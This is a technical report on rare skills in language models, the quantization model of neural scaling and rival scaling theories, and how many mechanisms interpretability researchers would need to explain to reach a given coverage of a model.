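# Rare skills in language models and how much of a model can be explained

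## Skills, mechanisms and what it means to explain a share of a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design the training process, but training produces the abilities, so no specification describes how a network does what it does, and researchers have to work it out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals.

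Explaining what a language model does on arbitrary inputs is hard, because it can continue anything from recipes to contracts to chess games, and many of its skills are rarely used. If a model consists of a few very common skills and an enormous number of rare ones, researchers could explain everything it does most often and still leave most of its skills unexplained. How serious that would be depends on whether they count every skill equally or weight each one by how often it is used.

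### Prediction and loss

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability of a whole passage as the product of these probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model so that real text gets a high probability.

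If a model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss on that token is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is 0 when the probability is 1, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. For example, suppose each word in "Stradivari worked in Cremona" is a token, and the model gives "worked" a probability of 1/4, "in" 1/2 and "Cremona" 1/32. The losses are 2, 1 and 5 bits, and the mean over these three words is 2.67. If further training teaches the model where Stradivari worked and raises the probability of "Cremona" to 1/2, the loss on that word falls from 5 bits to 1, and the mean falls to 1.33.

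One fact that helps on one token in three has removed half the loss. If the same fact helps only 250 times in a corpus of a billion tokens, the same gain of four bits per use lowers the mean loss by a millionth of a bit.

### Features, circuits and mechanisms

The network's parameters are numbers it learns in training that then stay fixed, while its activations are numbers it computes for each input. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, every token has its own list of activations, called a vector, and each layer adds to that vector. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks transform the vector at a single position. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into next-token probabilities.

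Ferrando and colleagues use "feature" to mean a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode, such as the text being in French. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. In a common working model, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the feature is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends in that direction.

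Many of a network's single units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things rather than carrying one feature each. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, as long as each feature is rarely active. For example, three features can be represented by three arrows of length one on a flat page, 120 degrees apart. When a single feature is active, a measurement along its arrow gives 1. When two are active together, their arrows partly cancel and each reading drops to one half. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions, but the readings are wrong whenever two are active together, which seldom happens if the features are rare.

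The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for undoing superposition, is a small second network. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up one learned direction for each active latent. The network is trained to rebuild the vector accurately with few active latents. Researchers hope each latent will match one feature of the model, but this is not guaranteed.

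Even a perfect list of features would not fully explain a model. Sharkey and colleagues point out that latents describe the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms, while the mechanisms themselves lie in the parameters and the operations that use them. A mechanism is a part of the network's computation that does one identifiable job, though this term, too, lacks an agreed formal definition. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together produce a particular behaviour. In one well-known case, a small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a method that researchers recognised only in retrospect.

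A skill is what a mechanism achieves, such as closing a bracket or recalling a capital city. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines skill and mechanism in the term "quantum", which means an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. A network has either learned a given quantum or it has not, and in their theory networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. Pairing each skill with exactly one mechanism makes counting possible, but it is a simplification, since a real network could reuse one piece of computation for many skills.

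### The long tail in word frequencies

Words are a familiar example of very uneven use. In a text, the k-th most common word occurs roughly 1/k times as often as the most common one, a pattern known as Zipf's law. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times; the exact law would give 34,986 for "of" and 23,324 for "and". Zipf's law is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. A power law appears as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes.

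Texts fit Zipf's law only loosely. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts* covers 31,075 texts from Project Gutenberg. Only about 15% of them fit the law well, though nearly half do under a slightly different definition. The frequencies of very rare words also fall faster than the 1/k rule predicts, and *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* describes a second, steeper slope at that end of the plot.

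The broad pattern of word frequency is clear, though. According to Business Insider's *Only 10 Words Make Up 25% Of The English Language*, the 100 most common words make up about half of English text and 50,000 words make up 95%, while covering the last 5% takes more than a million.

In *How Large a Vocabulary Is Needed For Reading and Listening?*, Nation (2006) gives a more careful count. Nation built fourteen lists of a thousand word families each, in order of frequency, and checked them against a separate million-word corpus of written British English. A word family groups a word with its inflections and derivatives, so "nationally" and "internationalism" both belong to "nation". The first thousand families covered 77.86% of the running words but only 10.1% of the distinct word forms. Words on none of the lists made up 2.65% of the running words and 34.96% of the distinct forms. By Nation's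 figures, a family from the first thousand appeared about 790 times on average, while a family from the fourteenth thousand that appeared at all did so about three times.

Word families have a long tail. Any one family in the fourteenth thousand by frequency accounts for about three words in a million in the corpus, but all the families beyond the first thousand together account for more than one word in five.

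Nation also describes an experiment in which Hu and Nation replaced low-frequency words in a piece of fiction with nonsense words and tested how well non-native readers understood it. Nobody understood the text adequately when one word in five was replaced, and a small minority did when it was one in ten. From a regression on the results, they estimated that most learners need to know 98% of the running words, which by Nation's count takes 8,000 to 9,000 word families for written English. A reader who knew only the first thousand families would know nearly four words in five and would probably not follow the story.

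None of this shows that a model's skills have the same distribution as words, because a skill can apply to thousands of different words or to only one word in a single context.

### Four measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of a model that researchers have explained. For the word counts, it can be measured in two ways, as the share of running words or as the share of distinct forms. For a language model, at least four measures are worth distinguishing. The use frequency of skill $k$, written $p_k$, is the share of predicted tokens on which the skill affects the prediction. Its gain per use, $g_k$, is the average loss on those tokens without the skill minus the average loss with it.

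- The share of skill uses is the sum of $p_k$ over the explained skills, divided by the sum over all skills.
- The share of the loss reduction is the same ratio with $p_k g_k$ in place of $p_k$, so that each use counts by how much it helped.
- The share of predictions explained in full is the fraction of tokens for which every contributing skill is among the explained ones.
- The share of distinct mechanisms is the number of explained mechanisms divided by the number the model has.

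A hypothetical model has ten skills and makes 100 predictions. Basic grammar contributes to all 100, and keeping to the topic contributes to 80. The other eight skills are pieces of specialist knowledge, used 18, 12, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 times. That is 60 uses in total, and no prediction uses more than one of them. Each use of grammar or topic removes 1 bit of loss, while each use of a specialist skill removes 3 bits, because the right word is very hard to guess without it.

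Suppose researchers explain skills 1 and 2 completely. They have explained 180 of 240 uses, or 75%. Those uses removed 180 bits, and the specialist skills removed another 180, so the explanation covers 50% of the loss reduction. The 60 predictions that involve a specialist skill remain partly unexplained, so 40% of predictions are fully explained. The researchers have explained two of the ten mechanisms, or 20%. The last column of the table gives the scores for a second team that explains only the eight specialist skills.

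| Measure | Skills 1 and 2 explained | Skills 3 to 10 explained |
|---|---|---|
| Skill uses | 75% | 25% |
| Loss reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions explained in full | 40% | 0% |
| Distinct mechanisms | 20% | 80% |

The second team has four fifths of the mechanisms and not one complete prediction, since grammar enters into all of them.

The gap between these scores depends on the assumptions. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a prediction monogenic if it relies on one skill and polygenic if it relies on several. If every prediction were monogenic, the share of skill uses explained would equal the share of predictions explained in full. If every skill also had the same gain per use, the share of the loss reduction explained would equal them too, and only the count of distinct mechanisms would differ. The simplest version of their theory includes both assumptions.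 The invented model includes neither, but its gains are still assumed to add up. When two skills overlap, so that either alone would have been enough, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

On a real model, loss is the easiest of these quantities to measure. Researchers replace some of the activations with a reconstruction, run the model and measure how much worse its predictions get. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test by Gao and colleagues, who inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents into OpenAI's GPT-4. This raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with only 10% as much compute. The test still measures reconstruction, and a latent can help reconstruct the activations even if no one can say what it represents.

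Counting mechanisms is harder, because nobody knows the total and it depends on how finely one divides the model. Nation faced the same problem in counting words, since a reader needs more word families to cover the same text when each family is smaller. A model's recall of capital cities could count as one mechanism or as nearly two hundred, so a figure for the share of distinct mechanisms means little until someone defines what counts as one.

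### The loss that remains and the loss already removed

Discussions of rare skills often confuse the loss a model's skills remove with the loss that remains. Suppose the invented model would have a mean loss of 6 bits per prediction with none of its skills. Its ten skills remove 360 bits over 100 predictions, or 3.6 bits per prediction, which leaves a loss of 2.4 bits. The remaining loss comes from skills the model lacks and from whatever in the text no skill could predict. An explanation of the model must account for the 3.6 bits its skills remove. Skills 1 and 2 remove 1.8 bits, so explaining them accounts for half of that. Dividing by the original 6 bits would give 30% and would count skills the model doesn't have against the explanation.

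The remaining loss can also be on quite different tokens from the loss a model has already removed. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for several of the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but they contributed little to the mean, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. A token with almost no loss may have been easy from the start, or the model's skills may have removed ten bits of loss from it, and the remaining loss does not distinguish the two cases. Evidence that most of the remaining loss comes from rare skills is therefore evidence about what models have yet to learn. Drawing conclusions from it about the skills an existing model already has requires a further argument.

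Suppose a larger version of the invented model learns forty more skills, each rarer than any of the first ten, that together reduce the loss by another 0.9 bits. The remaining loss falls to 1.5 bits, and the achieved reduction rises to 4.5 bits. The old explanation of skills 1 and 2 is as correct as before, but it now covers 40% of the loss reduction instead of 50%, and 4% of the mechanisms instead of 20%.

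If rare skills far outnumber common ones, explaining common behaviours cannot cover much of a model as measured by the number of distinct mechanisms. Under the other three measures, coverage depends on how quickly frequency of use falls from one skill to the next, how much a rare skill reduces loss when it is used, and how often a prediction needs a rare skill as well as the common ones.

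## The theory that models learn discrete skills in order of frequency

Nobody can yet list a language model's skills and count how often it uses each one, so the main theoretical case for a long tail of rare skills starts from neural scaling laws. A network's mean loss falls as a power law as its parameters or training data increase. The exponent is often around 0.1 across very different architectures and tasks, according to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024). Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain why mean loss falls smoothly even though particular abilities can appear abruptly as models grow.

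### The quanta hypothesis

The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. The hypothesis has three parts:

- **Discreteness.** Many prediction problems break down into a countable set of quanta, and a network's performance depends only on which of them it has learned.
- **A natural order.** Some quanta reduce the loss more than others. Ranking them by usefulness gives what Michaud and colleagues call the Q Sequence. A well-trained network learns the quanta in that order, and a larger one gets further down the list.
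- **Power-law use.** The frequencies at which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

Because models learn quanta in a fixed order, the number learned is enough to determine the loss. If the order varied, two networks that had each learned fifty quanta could have quite different losses.

The scaling curve follows a power law because the skill frequencies do, with a long tail of rare skills. If each skill were instead used half as often as the one before, so that the shares were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, less than 0.1% of uses would remain after ten skills, and the loss would fall exponentially with the number of skills.

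### From use frequencies to loss

Let the k-th quantum help on a share $p_k$ of predictions, where

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The denominator, a value of the Riemann zeta function, is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. The number $\alpha$ is the tail exponent, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail.

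The simplest derivation also assumes that every prediction is monogenic and that every quantum brings the same benefit: the mean loss on the predictions that use it is $b$ before the network learns it and $a$ afterwards. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has a mean loss of

$$L_n = a\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k + b\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k.$$

Only the last sum changes as the network learns. For large $n$, an integral approximates it well:

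$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

Substituting this gives

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The loss approaches a floor of $a$, and its excess over that floor falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. The exponent is $\alpha$ rather than $\alpha+1$ because the excess loss is a sum over all the skills the model has not yet learned, and summing the tail of a power law reduces its exponent by one.

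For example, let $\alpha = 1$, $b = 5$ bits and $a = 1$ bit. The three most common skills are then needed for 61%, 15% and 7% of predictions. The network's mean loss is 0.23 bits above its floor after it learns ten skills, and 0.024 bits above after a hundred. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the mean loss by only about 0.0002 bits, which is too small to see on a graph, but it lowers the loss from 5 bits to 1 on the predictions that need that skill. In this model, the mean loss can therefore fall smoothly even though the network learns each skill abruptly.

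Some skills may reduce the loss more than others. Michaud and colleagues also worked out a case in which each quantum predicts one particular token. Before the network learns the quantum, it can only guess the token from its overall frequency, so the loss is $-\log p_k$, which falls to zero once the quantum is learned. Rarer skills therefore reduce the loss more each time they are used, and the excess loss gains an extra term proportional to $n^{-\alpha}\log n$. On a log-log plot, the slope still approaches $-\alpha$ as $n$ grows.

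The slope approaches its limit slowly when $\alpha$ is small. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and a million learned skills, the formula gives a slope of about $-0.06$. A researcher who took that slope as the tail exponent would estimate $\alpha$ as 0.06 and think the tail heavier than it is.

### From skills to parameters and data

No one can observe $n$ directly, so the theory relates it to quantities that researchers control. One is the number of parameters, $N$. Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same capacity, $C$ parameters, so a network can hold about $N/C$ quanta and its excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. The parameter exponent, $\alpha_N$, therefore equals the tail exponent, $\alpha$.

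Equal capacity is a strong assumption, since recalling a capital city and adding long numbers probably don't need the same number of parameters. If the k-th skill needed parameters in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, then $n$ skills would need about $n^{3/2}$ parameters, and $\alpha_N$ would be two thirds of $\alpha$.

For data, the assumption is that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains some threshold number $\tau$ of examples that use it. Among $D$ examples, about $Dp_k$ use the k-th quantum. The last one learned is therefore the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$. Since $p_n$ is proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$,

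$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L - a \propto n^{-\alpha} \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

The data exponent $\alpha_D$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is always smaller than $\alpha_N$. Each additional skill needs the same number of parameters, but the rarer a skill is, the more text it takes to provide enough examples of it. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the excess loss takes twice the parameters or four times the data. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it takes 1,024 times the parameters or 2,048 times the data.

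This argument suits a network that goes through a fixed dataset many times. When a network sees each example only once, the number of training steps may limit how many quanta it learns. Michaud and colleagues assume that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the most common quantum takes $T$ steps, the n-th most common takes $Tn^{\alpha+1}$, and the exponent for steps is again $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

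The theory therefore predicts that $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, which can be tested without knowing any skill's frequency. But at the small exponents typical of neural networks, this is hard to distinguish from $\alpha_D = \alpha_N$. If $\alpha_N$ is 0.1, for example, the predicted $\alpha_D$ is 0.091. When Michaud and colleagues compared the prediction with exponents from earlier studies, they found the data too messy to support or contradict it.

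They also concede that the theory simplifies real training. In the theory, parameters and data each set a separate limit on the number of quanta a network learns. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, so developers can trade parameters against data. Skills may also depend on one another, so a network might have to learn a rarer skill before a common one that builds on it.

### Other ways to learn a list of skills

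Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), which Michaud and colleagues describe as arguably the closest earlier work, also describes a network that learns discrete items with Zipfian frequencies. Hutter calls these items features and assumes that one example is enough to learn each. The chance that a feature of frequency $p_k$ never appears among $D$ examples is $(1-p_k)^D$, or roughly $e^{-Dp_k}$. Features much more common than one in $D$ are therefore almost certain to appear, and much rarer ones are almost certain not to. As $D$ grows, the boundary between the two groups moves toward rarer features, as in the quantization model, and the expected loss has the same data exponent, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

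The two theories differ in how much luck matters. A feature expected to appear once is missing from 37% of training sets, so in Hutter's model two samples of the same size can produce noticeably different losses. A threshold of a hundred examples makes the boundary between learned and unlearned skills much sharper, because a skill expected to appear a hundred times will usually appear between 80 and 120 times.

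In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) questioned the assumption that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. Three of the four researchers who proposed the quantization model also worked on this paper. The team trained a small network on two independent tasks, one with a tenth of the weight of the other. Under the assumption, the rarer task should have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network began to make rapid progress on it just after finishing the common one. The paper calls this the Domino effect.

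Their explanation concerns the optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters during training. The optimiser uses each parameter's gradient, which indicates how a small change to that parameter would affect the loss. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so the network makes a tenth as much progress on a task with a tenth of the weight in the loss. Some other optimisers adjust for the gradient's size. In the extreme case, SignGD, every parameter moves by the same amount and the gradient determines only the direction. While the network is still learning the common task, that task determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned it, its gradient shrinks and the rarer task determines the direction of steps that are still full size.

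The Domino model is the simplest of three that Liu and colleagues built around this effect. In this model, a network learns skills one at a time and spends the same time on each. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of training steps, $S$, so the excess loss falls as $S^{-\alpha}$. The exponents for steps and parameters are equal, unlike in the quantization model, even though the two models have the same skills and frequencies.

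Strict succession requires each skill to be far more frequent than the next, but neighboring skills in a heavy tail have similar frequencies. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the hundredth and hundred-and-first skills differ in frequency by about 1%. In simulations, Liu and colleagues saw a clear Domino effect only for steep distributions and the first few skills. They don't claim that the model fully describes how loss scales.

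Their Geometry model lets skills interfere with one another. Each skill is a direction in the space of the network's parameters, and when there are more skills than dimensions, the directions must overlap. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 skills with frequencies proportional to $1/k$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. The quantization and Domino models both predict a parameter exponent of zero in that case, but the simulation gave about 0.34. The simulated skills had a long tail but shared parameters, and the overlap alone was enough to break the link between the loss exponent and the tail exponent.

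### The same scaling law without separate skills

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), explain the power law without assuming discrete skills. They treat a network as approximating one continuous function. The inputs may have thousands of coordinates, but they lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. A larger network divides this surface into smaller pieces and approximates the function more closely on each.

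The exponent comes from geometry. To cover a surface of dimension $d$ with pieces of width $w$, a network needs about $w^{-d}$ pieces. If the number of pieces is proportional to the number of parameters $N$, the width shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$. If the network fits a linear function to each piece, the error at a typical point is proportional to $w^2$ and the squared error to $w^4$, so the loss is proportional to $N^{-4/d}$. If it fits a constant to each piece, the loss falls as $N^{-2/d}$. Brill writes the general exponent as $c/d$, where $c$ depends on the kind of approximation and is at least 4 for networks built from linear pieces.

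On a 40-dimensional manifold, $c = 4$ gives an exponent of 0.1. The quantization model gives the same parameter exponent if $\alpha = 0.1$. In Sharma and Kaplan's account, however, extra parameters refine the network's approximation everywhere rather than adding new skills. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument from parameters to data, where more examples determine the function more precisely.

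Other theories also have a power-law tail, but its components need not be mechanisms. Bordelon and colleagues studied kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarities between examples. They split the error into contributions from eigenmodes, which are component functions somewhat like the frequencies that make up a sound. If the strengths of these eigenmodes follow a power law, the loss can too. The mathematics doesn't require an eigenmode to correspond to a fact or an algorithm that a person could identify.

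### Where a power law of skills could come from

Michaud and colleagues assume that use frequencies follow a power law, while Brill tries to derive it. Brill starts from the observation that different contexts require different behaviour, such as writing a sonnet, writing Python code or choosing a chess move. Brill represents the possible inputs as points on a lattice and joins two neighbouring points when the same function handles both. A single function can then handle all the inputs in a cluster of joined points, and Brill identifies that function with a quantum.

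The structure of real data is complicated and has no simple relation to the format of the inputs, so Brill treats the links as random. This lets him use percolation theory, the study of clusters on randomly filled lattices. When few neighbours are linked, all the clusters are finite. Once the proportion of links passes a critical threshold, one cluster spans the whole lattice and contains most of the linked points. At the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law.

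Brill's model therefore covers both accounts of scaling. Above the threshold, one enormous cluster dominates, and learning means approximating a single function more and more closely, as Sharma and Kaplan describe. At or below the threshold, the data form many separate clusters with a long tail of sizes, although the very largest sizes are missing below the threshold.

Even with separate clusters, the scaling law may not reflect the tail, because a network also needs capacity to approximate the function on each cluster. If the functions are easy to approximate, the network soon learns the large clusters, and the loss depends on how many clusters it has reached, which gives the exponent $\alpha$. If they are hard, the network uses its capacity on a few large clusters, and the exponent is $c/d$. For data in six or more dimensions, Brill calculates that $\alpha = 1$ and that each cluster has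 dimension $d = 4$, so a network with $c = 4$ is at the boundary between the two cases.

The value $\alpha = 1$ depends on a questionable step. At the threshold, the number of clusters of size $s$ is proportional to $s^{-5/2}$. Brill takes a cluster's rank $k$ to be proportional to the share of points in clusters at least as large, so size falls as $k^{-2}$. But a cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, which makes size fall as $k^{-2/3}$. That is too slow for the quanta derivation, because the frequencies would have no finite sum.

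Brill tested the predicted scaling laws on simulated clusters and found a good match across 50 random seeds. The simulations grow each cluster outwards from a starting point, so they build in the same weighting towards large clusters. The learner used a form of nearest-neighbour regression and was given each example's cluster. The match therefore supports the scaling calculations for such clusters but doesn't show that a neural network would discover them. Brill leaves it to future work to look for such clusters in natural data and to test whether networks' internal features mirror them.

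### What a scaling law can and cannot establish

In the table, $c/d$ is the exponent for smooth approximation and $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. Data and training steps share a column because both measure how much training a network receives.

| Theory | Parameter exponent | Data or step exponent | Long tail of separate skills? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | Yes |
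| Hutter | Not covered | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | Yes |
| Domino model | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | Yes |
| Sharma and Kaplan, extended by Bahri and colleagues | $c/d$ | $c/d$ | No |
| Brill, at or below the threshold | Smaller of $\alpha$ and $c/d$ | Smaller of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ and $c/d$ | Yes |
| Brill, above the threshold | $c/d$ | $c/d$ | No |

A single measured exponent fits theories with a long tail of skills and theories without one, because $\alpha$ and $d$ are both unknown. Comparing two exponents may not distinguish these theories either, since equal exponents would count against the original quantization model but fit both the Domino model, which has a long tail, and smooth approximation, which has none.

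Whether the best-known measurements favour the theory depends on how the curve is fitted. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data in their 2022 study of the Chinchilla language models. Given 0.34 for parameters, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, which is closer to 0.28 than if the two exponents were equal. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same results in 2024 and, as Brill reports, got 0.35 and 0.37, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. These values are consistent with equal exponents, and the data exponent is far from the predicted 0.26.

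Even if the tail exists, these curves don't directly show its exponent. Brill points out that a network's effective capacity may not grow in proportion to its parameter count. If capacity grows only with the width of the network's layers, a tail exponent of 1 would appear as a parameter exponent of about 0.39 in models shaped like Chinchilla.

Discreteness is also hard to test, because the theory is compatible with both sudden and gradual improvement. A prediction whose loss drops suddenly at one model size can be classed as monogenic, and one whose loss falls gradually can be classed as polygenic, with many quanta each contributing a little. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they allowed that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. In a January 2026 reassessment, Michaud favoured a less demanding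 version, which he calls the "weak quanta hypothesis", and acknowledged that he knew of no clean experiment that could falsify the theory.

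## How many mechanisms must be explained to reach a given share

Michaud and colleagues write that if the quantization hypothesis is correct, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta". Their power law gives the number of quanta researchers would have to explain to reach a given coverage. The coverage figures below are this report's own calculations from that power law, not published results, and they depend on its assumptions.

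### The coverage formula

In the simplest version of the theory, with one skill per prediction and the same benefit from every use, the share of skill uses explained is also the share of the loss reduction and of whole predictions explained. Suppose researchers explain the $n$ most common skills, which is the quickest way to raise coverage. The share of uses still unexplained, $R$, is the same tail sum that gave the excess loss:

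$$R = \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of skills they must explain:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1}{R\,\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

For 90% coverage, $R$ is 0.1. If $\alpha = 0.34$, then $\zeta(1.34)$ is about 3.54 and the number in brackets is 8.3. Raising it to the power 1/0.34, or 2.94, gives about 500 skills. If $\alpha = 0.083$, the number in brackets is similar, at 9.5, but the power is 12.05, so the answer is about 600 billion skills.

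The table uses three estimates of $\alpha$. The value 0.083 comes from the loss curve of the Pythia models, 0.24 from grouping one small model's predictions, and 0.34 from the parameter exponent fitted to the Chinchilla models.

| Tail exponent $\alpha$ | Skills for 50% | Skills for 90% | Skills for 99% | Factor for halving the unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 2,400 | $6 \times 10^{11}$ | $7 \times 10^{23}$ | 4,200 |
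| 0.24 | 10 | 8,400 | 120 million | 18 |
| 0.34 | 4 | 500 | 440,000 | 8 |

Halving the unexplained share multiplies $n$ by $2^{1/\alpha}$, whatever the starting point. At $\alpha = 0.34$, going from 90% to 95% coverage raises the number of skills from about 500 to about 3,900. At $\alpha = 0.083$, the same step raises it from 600 billion to nearly 3,000 trillion.

The pessimistic conclusion depends on the value of $\alpha$, which is not known well. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of the method behind the 0.24 estimate at 0.2 or more. Subtracting 0.2 gives $\alpha = 0.04$, for which 90% coverage takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ skills, too many even to list. Adding 0.2 gives $\alpha = 0.44$, for which it takes about 110 skills, few enough for a small team to explain.

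The formula also assumes that one power law holds at every rank. Michaud and colleagues measured the slope behind the 0.24 estimate between ranks 100 and 1,000, far from the 600-billionth skill. Word frequencies fall more steeply among very rare words, and skill frequencies might do the same. If they followed $\alpha = 0.083$ down to the 10,000th skill and $\alpha = 0.34$ after that, 90% coverage would take about 42,000 skills instead of 600 billion, even though the first 10,000 skills would look just as heavy-tailed as before.

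### Covering a model and covering the whole task

The sum above runs over infinitely many skills, but a network with $N$ parameters can hold only about $N/C$ of them if each takes up $C$ parameters. Nobody has measured $C$, but at a thousand parameters per skill, a trillion-parameter model would hold about a billion.

To find the coverage of such a model, divide the uses of the explained skills by the uses of the skills it has learned. If it has learned the $m$ most common skills and researchers have explained the first $n$, the share is

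$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k} \approx \frac{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1) - n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1) - m^{-\alpha}}.$$

For a billion skills and $\alpha = 0.083$, the denominator is $1.048 - 0.179 = 0.869$. Ninety percent of that is 0.782, so $n^{-\alpha}$ must be 0.266, which makes $n$ about 8.5 million. That is a lot of skills to explain, but it is about 70,000 times fewer than the 600 billion needed to cover 90% of the task.

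Explaining a given share of the model is easier than explaining the same share of the whole task, because researchers don't have to explain skills the model lacks. This model has the billion most common skills, which account for only 83% of the uses in the task. It has no relevant mechanism for the other 17% of predictions and does badly on them. Even explaining every mechanism in the model would cover only 83% of the task, so no study of this model could explain 90% of it.

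The number of skills needed rises with the size of the model, but more slowly than the number it has learned. These are the figures for $\alpha = 0.083$:

| Skills the model has learned | Share of the task's uses they cover | Skills for 90% of the model's own uses | As a share of its skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 70% | 83,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 billion | 83% | 8.5 million | 0.85% |
| 1 trillion | 90% | 340 million | 0.034% |

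With lighter tails, model size hardly matters, because the first billion skills already include nearly all uses. At $\alpha = 0.24$, about 6,800 skills account for 90% of the billion-skill model's uses, compared with 8,400 for the whole task. At $\alpha = 0.34$, about 500 skills account for 90% in both cases.

Most of the skills that must be explained are needed only for the last few percent of uses. In the billion-skill model with $\alpha = 0.083$, about 360 skills account for half of all uses. Explaining 90% of uses takes 8.5 million skills, and explaining 99% takes about 565 million, more than half of the model's skills.

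### Predictions that need several skills

So far we have assumed that each prediction needs only one skill. In the Pythia models, however, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues took this as a sign that most predictions are polygenic, meaning that they depend on several skills.

Suppose each prediction uses ten skills, chosen independently, and researchers have explained the skills behind 90% of uses. A prediction is fully explained only if all ten of its skills are, and the chance of that is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The chance would be 81% with two skills per prediction, 59% with five, and 0.5% with fifty.

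To fully explain 90% of predictions that each use ten skills, researchers would have to cover 98.95% of skill uses, since $0.9895^{10}$ is about 0.9. Covering 98.95% of uses instead of 90% raises the number of skills they must explain from 500 to about 380,000 for the whole task at $\alpha = 0.34$, and from 8.5 million to about 550 million in the billion-skill model at $\alpha = 0.083$.

Real skills are unlikely to be independent. Predicting a passage of chess commentary probably requires several rare chess skills at once, while predicting a recipe requires none of them. Suppose 100 predictions use ten skills each, for a total of 1,000 uses. At 90% coverage, 100 of those uses are unexplained. If they are concentrated in ten predictions, the other 90 predictions are fully explained. If they are spread evenly, every prediction contains one, and none is fully explained. The share of predictions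 fully explained can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 90% at the same coverage of uses, and the 35% figure assumes that skills are independent.

The direction of the correlation is an empirical question. Rare skills that occur together in specialised text would raise the figure, but it could be close to zero if almost every prediction combines many common skills with one rare one, such as recalling a particular name or fact.

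Full explanation is also a demanding standard. A researcher who understands nine of the ten skills behind a prediction may know why the model predicted a city, for instance, but not why it predicted Cremona. Whether the tenth skill matters depends on how much it changed the prediction and on what the explanation is for.

### Skills that differ in benefit

The share of the loss reduction explained depends on how much each use of a skill lowers the loss. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues consider the case where every skill, however rare, multiplies the probability of the right token by the same factor. A factor of four, for example, always removes two bits of loss. In this case, the share of the loss reduction explained still equals the share of uses explained.

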